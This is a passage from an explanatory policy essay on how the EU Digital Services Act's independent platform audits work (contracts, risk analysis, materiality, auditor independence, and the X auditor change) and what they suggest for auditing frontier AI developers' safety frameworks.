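# Digital Services Act independent audits as a template for auditing frontier AI developers

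## What the Digital Services Act audits are and why AI policy looks to them

The Digital Services Act is a 2022 European Union law that sets duties for online services. *The Digital Services Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, lists marketplaces, social networks, app stores, and travel and accommodation platforms among the services covered. The law also covers search engines. Platforms must let people report illegal content, explain why they removed a post, and give its author a way to appeal. The largest services have further duties. Unusually, they must pay an outside auditor every year to judge whether they comply with the law, and then publish the auditor's report.

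That duty matters to people who work on AI policy because they face a similar problem. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but outsiders mostly have to trust that the companies follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could check, and uses the Digital Services Act as its example of a law that already requires compliance audits.

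### Services, supervisors and duties

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates such a service as a "very large online platform" (VLOP) or "very large online search engine" (VLOSE), and the service then has four months to comply. The threshold depends only on reach, not on how dangerous the service is. The Commission designates individual services rather than companies, so Google has five entries on its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. The others include TikTok, X, Wikipedia, Booking.com, the fashion retailer Zalando and several pornography sites. In November 2026 the list had 28 services.

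The Commission supervises these services together with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators, each responsible for the companies established in its country. Ireland's coordinator has the largest share, since Google, Meta, TikTok and X all have their EU base there. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding of a breach, and then make a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. By November 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

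Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, requires an audit of every obligation in Chapter III of the Act, along with any commitments the company has made under the Act's codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Some of the Chapter III duties are clerical, such as naming a point of contact for the authorities. Others take work to verify but have a fairly definite answer, such as whether a platform labels its advertisements. Article 34 requires the company to assess, every year, the "systemic risks" that its service poses to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to mitigate whatever risks it finds. The same auditor therefore has to reach a conclusion, in the same report, on a contact address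 and on a platform's handling of risks to democratic elections.

The codes of conduct, by contrast, are voluntary, but auditors check the companies that sign them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that the EU brought a code on illegal hate speech under the Act in 2025, and that five of the seven platforms that had signed it included results for it in that year's audit reports. A code on disinformation followed and enters the audits in the 2026 round. This may be the more relevant half of Article 37 for AI, because a frontier developer's safety policy is also a commitment that the company wrote or accepted for itself. The codes show that a law can require audits of voluntary commitments.

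### What an auditor does

In an audit, someone from outside a company collects evidence of what it did and reports how well that meets a set of criteria. The criteria are accounting rules in a financial audit and legal duties in an audit under the Act. The audit provides assurance, which is a reason for people who cannot check for themselves to believe the conclusion.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the "delegated regulation" for short, contains the detailed rules for these audits. It requires "reasonable" assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. An auditor who reaches that level can still be wrong, and a good result does not mean that a platform is harmless. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the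 documents do not establish whether companies are keeping their users safe.

Audits under the Act are easy to confuse with certification, in which a company receives a certificate for meeting a published standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. Outsiders can learn little from the certificate except that the company passed. An audit report under the Act instead gives a separate, reasoned conclusion on each duty, which can be negative.

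In a regulatory inspection, Commission officials act under public authority and can fine the platform, whereas an auditor works under a contract with the company and can only report. A negative audit conclusion is therefore one firm's professional judgement and carries no penalty, and the Commission can judge the platform more harshly or more leniently than the auditor did. The delegated regulation's opening recital describes audits as one of several sources of information for regulators.

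An auditor can get from a duty to a conclusion in two basic ways, and the difference between them matters a good deal. For example, a platform must tell someone who reported illegal content what it decided "without undue delay". Suppose the platform takes that to mean within 72 hours.

- In **controls testing**, the auditor examines the company's internal procedures for meeting the duty. Does a written process exist? Does the system raise an alert when a report has waited too long, and did staff act on the alerts during the year?
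- In **substantive testing**, the auditor checks directly whether the company met the duty, for example by drawing a sample of user reports from the database and measuring how long each reply took.

Working controls give some reason to think that good results will last, but a company can have an orderly procedure and still reply late. Substantive testing catches late replies, though only in the data the auditor sampled. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), a study by the firm's Dutch arm, found that auditors reached negative conclusions on the duty in this example more often than on any other in 2025.

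Under the delegated regulation, auditors must examine the company's controls for every duty and also analyse, from the evidence, whether the company complied. Hands-on tests, such as experiments on a recommendation algorithm, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary. In practice, the balance between reviewing controls and testing compliance directly depends heavily on what the auditor finds. KPMG reports that the auditors at Zalando never considered the company's controls sufficient to support a conclusion, so they always had to do at least some substantive testing.

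### What a governance audit of an AI developer would examine

Most outside scrutiny of AI has focused on models. For example, an evaluator gets access to a new system and tests whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. In a governance audit, outsiders instead examine how a company identifies, decides on and controls risks.

A governance audit would naturally start with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do at each threshold. These frameworks typically concern catastrophes, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or humans losing control of an AI system. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add certain safeguards before it releases any model above a given level of capability. A governance auditor would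 want to see the risk assessment for the latest model and know whether staff ran the promised tests on time. The auditor would also read the record of the release decision to find out who saw the results and who signed off. The safeguards themselves need checking too, because a decision to install a filter doesn't show that the filter works.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers look well beyond the published policy and the organisation chart for evidence. They could read internal reports, interview staff, and inspect monitoring systems and code. The proposal also distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which establishes whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. A company could pass a compliance review with a framework so weak that it rules out almost nothing.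 Platform auditors have to judge quality too, because Article 35 legally requires a platform's measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should examine the whole company. They want auditors to cover internal use, information security and safety decision-making, with access to governance records and staff as well as to the models. They argue that a model can do harm before any customer uses it, for instance if the developer uses it internally or a thief copies it, and that tests of released products would miss both cases.

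Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for such audits. They place the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest level. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The EU's delegated regulation counts deliberate omissions among the misstatements that an auditor should be highly confident of having caught. It is not obvious where the EU's term "reasonable assurance" would fall on the four-level scale, so a legislator who copied it into an AI law might be demanding more than anyone can yet deliver.

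### Why the platform audits are a natural model

Outside scrutiny of frontier developers has so far been mostly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues write that when a developer lets outsiders see non-public information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. Companies have much less control under the Act, which fixes the audit's scope and requires an audit every year. They must publish the report within three months of receiving it, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on audit reports under the Digital Services Act*, and may redact passages only in exceptional cases and with reasons.

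An AI auditor would be in much the same position as the platform auditors, who have to assess how technology companies manage risks that nobody has fully defined, on systems that change constantly. Many other industries have compulsory outside audits, but financial auditors, for example, work with accounting rules that took generations to settle. The subject matter also overlaps a little, since the delegated regulation gives chat functions built on large language models as an example of something a platform's auditor might have to examine.

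DSA audits also have a track record, which proposals for AI audits lack. Three rounds of reports have appeared since 2024, though the third is still incomplete.

| Round | Services owing an audit report | Reports published |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 19 |
| 2025 | 25 | 23 by December 2025 |
| 2026 | 24 | Some still missing on 1 December 2026 |

The first two rows use KPMG's counts. The two services missing in 2025 were Temu and the pornography site XNXX, and neither was necessarily late. A service's first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the service of its designation. The auditor then has a year to finish, and the company has another three months to publish. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024 and XNXX on 10 July 2024, so their final deadlines were around the end of December 2025 and in February 2026, respectively.

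The figure of 24 for 2026 comes from the European Commission's list of 28 designated services. It excludes four that joined during 2026 and have not yet completed a first audited year: WhatsApp, Reddit, Roblox, and ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The figure is one lower than in 2025 because the pornography site Stripchat fell below the threshold and lost its designation. It is too early to give a total for the audit reports published for 2026. Scott and Jahangir found on 1 December that some of the year's documents had yet to appear, possibly again in part because of staggered deadlines.

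Three rounds of audits are enough to learn from, but there is no official verdict on them. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened an evaluation of the whole Act, which it hopes to complete by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* singles out some provisions, but not the audits. Researchers have been blunter, as in the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). That is a fair question, and the answer may differ for different parts of the audit design. Anyone building an AI audit on this model needs to know which parts worked, which failed, and which would carry over from platforms to frontier AI developers.

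## How an audit runs, from contract to published report

The delegated regulation sets the order of the work. Some steps must come early so that neither the company nor the auditor can adjust them once results arrive. The 2025 audit of Google Play, the Android app store, is a convenient example because the report that Google (2025) published includes its contract with the auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), and the contract gives the dates of most of the steps.

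### Contract and handover

Once the company has chosen an auditor and checked that it is independent and competent, the two sign a written agreement. Under Article 7 of the regulation, the agreement must list every duty and commitment under audit. It must also set out who is responsible for what, who may sign the report, how the auditor requests data, when the work starts and ends, and how the two sides settle disputes. The auditor must attach the agreement and any other contract about the audit to the report, and point out later changes.

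Google and EY's contract, published as an annex, shows that they signed on 10 January 2025, more than seven months into the twelve-month audit period, so EY could examine much of the year only in retrospect. One clause lets them leave duties out of the audit if they fall outside EY's experience and EY decides it cannot address them. This appears to conflict with the regulation, which requires an audit of every duty and lets a company hire several auditors if one firm lacks the expertise. Google's list of excluded provisions gives no sign that they used the clause, but outsiders know about it only because the contract was published.

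Before the auditor starts any procedure, the company must hand over a first set of documents. The European Commission lists them in Article 5:

- a description of the company's internal controls for each duty, with the indicators it tracks, all current and past measurements, and its benchmarks (its own measures of compliance);
- its own analysis of where it might breach the rules, if it has made one;
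- an explanation of who decides what, how the compliance department works, and how the relevant IT and algorithmic systems interact.

The auditor can ask for more at any time. Still, its first picture of the company is one that the company drew.

### Estimating the risk of a wrong conclusion

The auditor's own work begins with a risk analysis. For each duty, it estimates the "audit risk", which is the risk that it will reach the wrong conclusion. Article 9 requires it to consider three components, which the European Commission defines roughly as follows:

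- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its use and context, and the duty itself. A marketplace has different inherent risks from a search engine.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's internal controls fail to prevent a misstatement, or to detect and correct it in time.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor fails to detect a misstatement that matters to its conclusion.

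A "misstatement" is an omission, misrepresentation or error, deliberate or not, in what the company gives the auditor. The definitions are slightly inconsistent, since inherent risk is about breaking the law and the other two are about bad information. This may not matter much in practice. For example, Google's managers signed a statement that Google Play had complied with its duties apart from listed exceptions, so any breach missing from that list would make the statement false.

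The regulation has no formula for combining the three. Financial auditors do have one, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants built into US auditing standards in the early 1980s:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

A breach escapes the audit only if it occurs, the company's controls miss it, and the auditor misses it too. The auditor can only estimate the first two risks, but it can lower the third, called detection risk, by doing more work. It therefore decides how much audit risk to accept and calculates how low detection risk must be to stay within that limit.

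Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. If the company's controls miss a breach, the auditor's chance of missing it too must be no more than one in eight.

The permitted detection risk affects how many hours the auditor must work, because it determines how large a sample the auditor needs. For example, suppose an auditor is testing the duty to answer reports of illegal content without undue delay, and would see a breach if 5% of replies were late. The auditor draws reports at random and investigates further if it finds even one late reply. If exactly 5% are late, the chance that a sample of *n* reports contains no late reply is 0.95 to the power *n*. The sample must be large enough to bring that chance below the permitted detection risk.

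| Company's controls | Control risk | Highest permitted detection risk | Reports to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.625 | 10 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.125 | 41 |
| None that work | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 55 |

When controls are weak, the auditor therefore has to do more direct testing. The first round of audits fits this pattern. KPMG (2026) found that auditors tested most duties substantively or with a mix of substantive and controls testing, and recommended more controls.

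The numbers look more exact than they are, because an auditor has no statistics from which to derive an inherent risk of 0.8. The formula also treats its estimates as independent, although a company with careless controls may well be careless about the duty too. It covers only missed breaches, but under the regulation, finding a breach where there was none is also an error. The regulation limits the trade-off as well, because the auditor must directly analyse compliance with every duty, however good the controls are.

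Article 9 requires auditors to draw on earlier audits of the service, official guidance and published audits of similar services where these exist, and to update the risk analysis if new evidence materially changes it. The published analysis can contain little detail. EY's risk analysis for Google Play takes up six pages of the report, although Google lists about 75 provisions as applicable to the service.

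### Fixing the method in advance

Next, the auditor writes a plan for judging whether the company has met each duty. Under Article 10, the plan must include the audit criteria, every test and analysis the auditor intends to perform, and the evidence it intends to use. The auditor may change the plan later, and must do so if it has reasonable doubts about the company's information, but it has to describe every change in the report. The criteria are set in advance because someone who chooses them after seeing the data can usually find some that give a convenient answer. Scientists preregister experiments for much the same reason.

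The plan must also state a materiality threshold, which the European Commission defines as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or together, would reasonably affect the auditor's findings, conclusions and opinions. In the example above, the threshold was 5% late replies. If a platform answers a million reports and is late with a hundred, it has broken the literal rule a hundred times, but few people would want the auditor to reach a negative conclusion because of that.

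The regulation sets no figure for the threshold, and auditors may express it in words instead of numbers, which gives them a good deal of power. If the auditor in the example chose 10% instead of 5%, the required sample would fall from 41 reports to 20, and the platform could be late twice as often and still pass. Readers need to know the threshold to judge a positive conclusion.

The auditor carries out its controls testing and substantive testing only at this point. It must choose the sample size and method without interference from the company and justify both in the report. EY planned to spend January to March 2025 on "walkthroughs" of Google Play's processes, clear up open questions by the end of May, and finish testing by the end of June. Draft reports were due from 28 July and final reports on 28 August, so Google presumably had about a month with the drafts.

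### The report and the next audit

Auditors have to use the fixed report template in the European Commission's *Annexes to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023). It opens with the service, the audited period, and the names, qualifications and interests of everyone on the audit team. A summary gives the overall opinion and the conclusion on each duty. In the longest part, the auditor records for each duty the criteria and threshold, the procedures and the reasons for choosing them, the results, the evidence, and any recommendations with a deadline. A reader with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand the findings. The annexes include the contracts, the risk analysis and the results of any tests.

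The reports differ in layout despite the official template. EY wrote the main report on Google Play in the accounting profession's own format and put the template in one appendix and the findings on each duty, which fill nearly 140 pages, in another. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), by contrast, begins with the first page of the template.

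The auditor sends the finished report to the company. According to the memorandum introducing the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023), the company should pass it on to the Commission and the national coordinator within a month. The company then publishes the report, with any redactions.

Meanwhile the next audited period is already running, because Article 3 requires each period to start immediately after the previous one ends. The first period is usually shorter than a year because the auditor must also finish the report within the one-year deadline. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covered about nine months, from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. In the following round, the audited period for Google Play began on 1 June 2024.

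Each audit also covers the previous one. Undergoing an audit is itself one of the audited duties, so an auditor has to check whether the company chose an eligible auditor, cooperated, and responded to the recommendations. An auditor can hardly judge all of that while its own audit is still going on. Article 16 therefore requires the auditor to examine the previous year's audit, plus the company's cooperation and non-interference in the current one. This is a little awkward when the same firm carried out both audits, because it is then examining a relationship in which it took part, and it must explain how it stayed objective.

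### The argument over flexible standards

The regulation sets the order of the steps and the form of the report, but it leaves most of the method to auditors. The European Commission wanted to allow "sufficient flexibility for the development of good practices". It published a draft in May 2023 and received 44 replies within four weeks. Those it consulted agreed that auditors should give reasonable assurance, but they disagreed on how much work this should involve. Some platforms asked for an audit of their compliance on a single date instead of over the full period. Some auditors and platforms preferred one overall opinion, while civil society groups wanted a conclusion on every duty. The Commission kept the full period and the separate conclusions.

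The large audit firms did not welcome the freedom to define their own criteria. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* says they argued that auditors do not usually do this, and warned of a race to the bottom and of reports that readers could not compare. Their European lobby group wrote to the Commission that criteria developed by the platforms could be highly subjective, according to Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act*. In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, their reply to the consultation, Meßmer, Degeling and Jaursch praised the templates but asked for standardised descriptions of each risk, so that readers could compare audits. They also criticised numerical scores for probability and severity.

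Other critics thought the flexibility would help the large firms. Many expected the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to dominate, according to the DSA Observatory, which cites Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, as an example. After the Commission adopted the regulation, a Verfassungsblog post argued that open standards favour consultancies with the resources to develop their own approach, at the expense of non-profits and specialists in content moderation. This is plausible, but stricter rules might have favoured the large firms just as much, since some of them had asked the Commission to apply existing audit standards, which they already knew well.

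Most first-round audit reports were based on ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's existing general standard for assurance work other than financial audits. KPMG counted 17 such reports. The exceptions were the reports on Wikipedia and X, and BDO (2025) used the standard when it audited X the following year.

A general standard like this helps an auditor plan the work and weigh evidence, but it cannot define how clearly an influencer must label a paid post. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared eight audit reports on that subject and found "striking inconsistencies" in how auditors worked, what they measured and what they counted as compliance, which confirmed the warning about comparability.

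The prediction about large firms also came true, at least for social media. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists eight social media platforms in the first round, and Big Four firms audited seven of them. Flexible standards may not be the cause, since a firm also needs a large staff to audit dozens of duties within months. The European Commission can still promote voluntary audit standards under Article 44 of the Act, but as of July 2026 it had made no change to the regulation itself beyond a correction.

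### The same sequence at an AI developer

Suppose a frontier AI developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if the results exceed a threshold. The contract would list that promise along with the others. The developer would hand over its test procedures, past results and a description of how it decides on releases. The auditor would then estimate how likely the developer is to break the promise, for example under commercial pressure, and how likely its internal checks are to catch the breach. Before examining any evidence in detail, the auditor would write down what counts as a breach.

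An AI law could adopt all of these steps without redesigning them. It could also copy the rules on annexing the contract, disclosing changes in method and checking the company's conduct in the previous audit. These rules may be even more useful in AI, where the terms of outside scrutiny are rarely public.

The content of the risk analysis would be harder to supply. Platform auditors can now consult earlier reports on the same service and its competitors, but the first AI auditors would have no such reports. They might also have to accept less audit risk. If audit risk were set at 1% instead of 5% and the other figures in the example stayed the same, the permitted detection risk would fall from one in eight to one in forty.

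Materiality needs the most rethinking. A percentage threshold makes sense for replies to user reports, which are numerous and mostly minor. But a developer might release only a few major models in a year, and a single skipped test could matter more than all the tests it ran properly. For promises that must be met before a release, the threshold should probably be zero, and the auditor should examine every release instead of a sample.

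Yearly audits alone would be too slow for frontier AI developers. If Google Play had breached a duty in June 2024, the public might not have read about it until November 2025. That delay is tolerable for a duty that a platform performs every day, because the finding can still improve its later conduct. But a dangerous AI release might already have caused harm by the time a yearly report covered it. The delegated regulation recognises that more frequent audits may be necessary in some cases. A sensible version for AI developers would keep the unbroken yearly audit period, so that a company cannot improve its conduct just for an inspection date. It would also add a short check before each major release of whether the company has kept the promises that apply to that release.

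## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Article 37 of the Act requires the company to undergo the audit at its own expense, so the company chooses the audit firm, negotiates the fee and signs the contract. Under Article 4 of the delegated regulation, the company must check that a firm is independent of it before selecting that firm. Neither text requires the Commission to approve the choice, and no authority licenses firms for this work.

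Companies pay their financial auditors too, but shareholders formally appoint those auditors, and public bodies oversee the profession. In late 2025, for example, the UK regulator fined BDO, which now audits X, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence. The DSA Observatory, which reports the fine, notes that the case was unrelated to X.

### The independence rules

Article 37(3), in the text that Prighter reproduces, requires an auditor to be independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. It sets three specific tests:

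- The firm has not provided the company, or any legal person connected to it, with non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit begins. It must also commit to providing none in the 12 months after the audit ends.
- The firm has not audited the company under the Act for longer than 10 consecutive years.
- The firm's fee does not depend on the result of the audit.

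The firm also needs technical competence, proven expertise in risk management, and proven objectivity and professional ethics. If several firms share an audit, they can pool their expertise, but each one, including any subcontractor, must be independent.

Recital 8, in the preamble to the delegated regulation, gives examples of services that create a conflict of interest, including training, advising on internal controls, building or maintaining relevant systems, and moderating content as a subcontractor. Even a one-off test of the platform's moderation tools counts if the company commissioned it for internal purposes. Statutory financial audits do not disqualify a firm, so the firm that audits a company's accounts can also audit its compliance with the Act. That firm may have a larger fee at stake in the financial audit than in the compliance audit.

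The company must not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit. The European Commission explains that the company should not use contract terms or any other "limitations or incentives" to steer the auditor's methods, evidence or conclusions.

The two audit reports on X, the social network, show how loosely firms can apply these tests. FTI Consulting, an advisory firm, carried out the 2024 audit and made a declaration of interests, which X published with the report. In it, FTI said it had checked for conflicts and had used only staff who had done no work on X for at least 12 months. But the Act applies the 12-month rule to the whole organisation, and FTI did not say there whether its other staff had done related work for X. The contract is titled "Statement of Work #2", so there was presumably a first one, though it may have been part of the same audit.

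BDO took over X's audit from FTI in 2025. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO declares that it also provides X with other assurance work and "related permissible professional services". The Act allows this if the services are unrelated to the audited matters. BDO tested compliance with Article 37(3) by examining its own independence, and reached a positive conclusion. It should have examined FTI's independence, because this check applies to the previous year's audit.

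### The theory of audit capture

Before the Act became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned in *Taming the Few* that the largest platforms could use their market power against the auditors they hire. They called this threat "audit capture", in which the auditor gradually comes to serve the company that hires it, and risks to society go undiscovered or look smaller than they are.

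An auditor can come to favour the platform it audits without being bribed. Laux explains why in the interview *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (Laux and Sutcliffe, 2022). Only a few platforms are large enough to need an audit, so a firm that wants the work has to please one of them. The firm also depends on the platform for data, and the firm's data scientists know that their best-paid next job is probably in the industry they are auditing. Laux compares auditors to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when three agencies with over 90% of the market gave inflated ratings to subprime mortgages. The agencies also took account of each other's ratings, so competition did little to correct the error.

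Laux and his colleagues were criticising the Commission's original proposal. The European Parliament then pushed for the 12-month rule on non-audit services, which Laux welcomed, and the final Act includes it. The rules now partly cover most of the pressures he describes.

| Pressure on the auditor | Rule in the Act | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting income from the client | No related services for 12 months before and after | Unrelated services, and the financial audit |
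| A long, comfortable relationship | At most 10 consecutive years | Nine renewals, with no firm reaching the limit before 2033 |
| Payment for a good result | No fee that depends on the result | A new contract for a lenient auditor |
| Direct pressure during the audit | No interference | Pressure that neither side reports |
| The prospect of a job at the client | No specific rule | An auditor joining the company straight after the audit |

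An auditor will receive this year's fee whatever it concludes, but the company can hire another firm next year, which is probably the biggest gap in the auditor's independence.

As a rough illustration, suppose a firm has just finished its first audit of a platform and normally has a 95% chance of keeping the client each year. Over the nine renewals that the Act allows, it can expect 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 7.0 further audits. If a critical report cuts the chance of the first renewal to 50%, the expected number falls to 0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁸), or about 3.7. The firm loses the expected profit on more than three audits, even though its fee for the critical report was safe. If the Act limited firms to three years instead of ten, the firm would lose the expected profit on less than one audit.

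The percentages are invented. A firm known for leniency could lose business elsewhere, but the platforms buy these audits, and they may not object to a lenient auditor.

### How X changed its auditor

X is the clearest test of the theory so far. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks, and FTI started the company's first audit in March 2024. FTI made 328 requests for information, repeating some because X had not supplied what it first asked for. In August FTI reached negative conclusions on parts of X's risk assessment and on its risk mitigation. No other auditor did so in the first round, according to the DSA Observatory.

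X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It followed some of FTI's recommendations, such as fixing the route to a contact page, but refused those tied to FTI's negative conclusion on risk assessment. X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duty was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The DSA Observatory reports that X also refused the recommendations on risk mitigation, and considers X's justification weak.

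On 26 March 2025, seven months into the next audited period, X agreed terms with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating. FTI had not followed that advice, so X could expect a less critical report from BDO. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the risk provisions on which FTI had criticised X. BDO's overall opinion was formally negative because of those gaps, but it reached no negative conclusion on any single duty.

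In its earlier reply to FTI, X addressed at least 30 findings. Its reply to BDO (X, 2025) has ten entries, and in each one X notes that the auditor made no recommendation.

The Commission's investigation does not explain the whole difference. FTI had also reached a negative conclusion on the protection of minors, because X generally accepted whatever age users entered, and had recommended strong age verification. X declined, arguing that few of its users were minors and that the Act does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to establish someone's age. The duty to protect minors was not among the ten under investigation, yet BDO, the next auditor, reached a favourable conclusion on it even though X had rejected FTI's recommendation. X may have improved its protections in the meantime, or BDO may have found the legal argument convincing.

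The change of firm may have an innocent explanation. The Act does not require companies to keep their auditor, and other EU rules require some auditors to rotate, since a new firm may notice what the old one missed. AliExpress changed auditors in the same year, although KPMG, its first auditor, had reached no negative conclusion on its risk management. FTI was an unusual choice because it did not use the accounting profession's general assurance standard and stated in its report that it had no firm-wide quality policy. X may have wanted the kind of report its competitors had, or FTI may not have wanted the job again.

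In its reply to the second audit, X gave no reason for changing auditors, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, 17 kept their auditor. Other audit firms can see from X's case that a company can replace a critical auditor without publicly explaining why, but one change after a critical report does not prove that auditors have become more lenient.

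A mild audit may help a company more than good publicity would. The European Commission's decision (2026) to fine X for breaching transparency duties responds to a claim X made about the independent audit's conclusions, so X evidently thought the audit could help its defence.

### What X paid

The public does not know what X paid either firm. The annexed contracts would show it, but companies can remove confidential information from the published version and send the full one to the authorities. In the 2024 report, the pages of FTI's contract are almost blank, though the electronic file's outline still lists a missing clause headed "Staffing and Fees". In BDO's report, the contract appendix contains only the word "confidential".

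This secrecy makes the independence rules harder to check. A very low fee might mean that the auditor could afford little testing, while a very high one could make the auditor dependent on its client. Readers would also want to compare the audit fee with what the company pays the same auditor for other work. Large companies in the EU already have to disclose both figures for their financial auditors, so it is hard to see why platform audits need more confidentiality.

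### Other ways to appoint and pay

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor, set the fee and charge the company, or all the companies could pay into a common fund. The Act already uses a levy of this kind to fund the Commission's own supervision. Under Article 43, the Commission charges designated services an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income.

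Laux and Sutcliffe discuss having the regulator appoint the auditor, along with two milder reforms. One is compulsory rotation, which already applies to certain auditors in the EU after seven years with the same client. The other is the French system of joint audits, in which a company must appoint two firms to work together. This can help smaller audit firms enter the market and would make it harder for the company to win over both auditors, though the company still chooses them.

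In their joint statement *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics call for non-profit auditors to have funding that does not depend on demand from platforms. The two groups investigate platforms from outside, without a contract, which makes capture less likely. But they lack the access to internal systems and staff that a paid auditor gets, so their work can supplement a compliance audit but probably not replace it.

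Some of the best evidence on how to appoint auditors comes from pollution audits. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. The results also may not carry over to audits of online platforms, because measuring pollution is much easier than judging how a platform manages risks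 to elections.

Appointment by a regulator has its own drawbacks. Company staff might tell the auditor less because it would seem to be working for the authority that can fine the company. The auditor would also have a reason to please the regulator. If the Commission were already investigating a platform, an auditor hoping for another appointment might hesitate to conclude that the platform had complied.

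### Choosing an auditor for an AI developer

Frontier AI developers that invite outside scrutiny usually pick the evaluator themselves. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have examined unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Both organisations started with philanthropic funding. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

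Refusing fees removes an evaluator's most obvious incentive to please a developer, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access, which is the problem Laux describes with data. It cannot evaluate anything without access, and a developer can decline to invite a harsh evaluator again. Developers can therefore use access to influence these organisations, much as clients can use fees to influence accounting firms. A legal right to access would protect the evaluators' independence as well as improve their evidence.

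Capture could be a greater danger in AI than among platforms because auditors would have even fewer potential clients. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, and not all of them work at the frontier. An audit firm that lost one leading developer might lose a large share of its market. Its staff would also have the skills that developers pay most for, so an AI law should add a waiting period before individual auditors can take jobs at companies they have audited.

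The ban on result-dependent fees could go into an AI law unchanged. The 12-month rule needs more care because, under a rule like recital 8, an organisation that had tested a model for a developer's internal purposes could not audit that developer for a year. This might exclude many of the people best qualified to do the audit. Legislators could avoid this by making such tests part of the audit, under the auditor's control, so they no longer count as a separate service.

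An AI law should not let developers choose their own auditors, as the DSA does. It would be better for a public body to assign each developer an auditor from an approved list for a single term of perhaps three years, with a levy on developers to pay for it. The auditor would then not need to please the developer to get its contract renewed. The public body would need some independence from the rest of government, since governments also buy AI systems and may want their own country's developers to beat foreign competitors.

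If legislators leave the choice to developers, they should at least require a fixed term of several years and publication of the fee. EU law already bars companies from dismissing a financial auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatment. A similar rule would do little under one-year contracts like those in the platform audits, because the developer could wait for the contract to end. It would protect auditors more under a longer term, especially if a developer that changed auditors had to publish its reasons and let the departing firm respond.

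## Why so few firms do these audits

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. PwC, the other Big Four firm, did none. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, audited Wikipedia.

### Who audited whom

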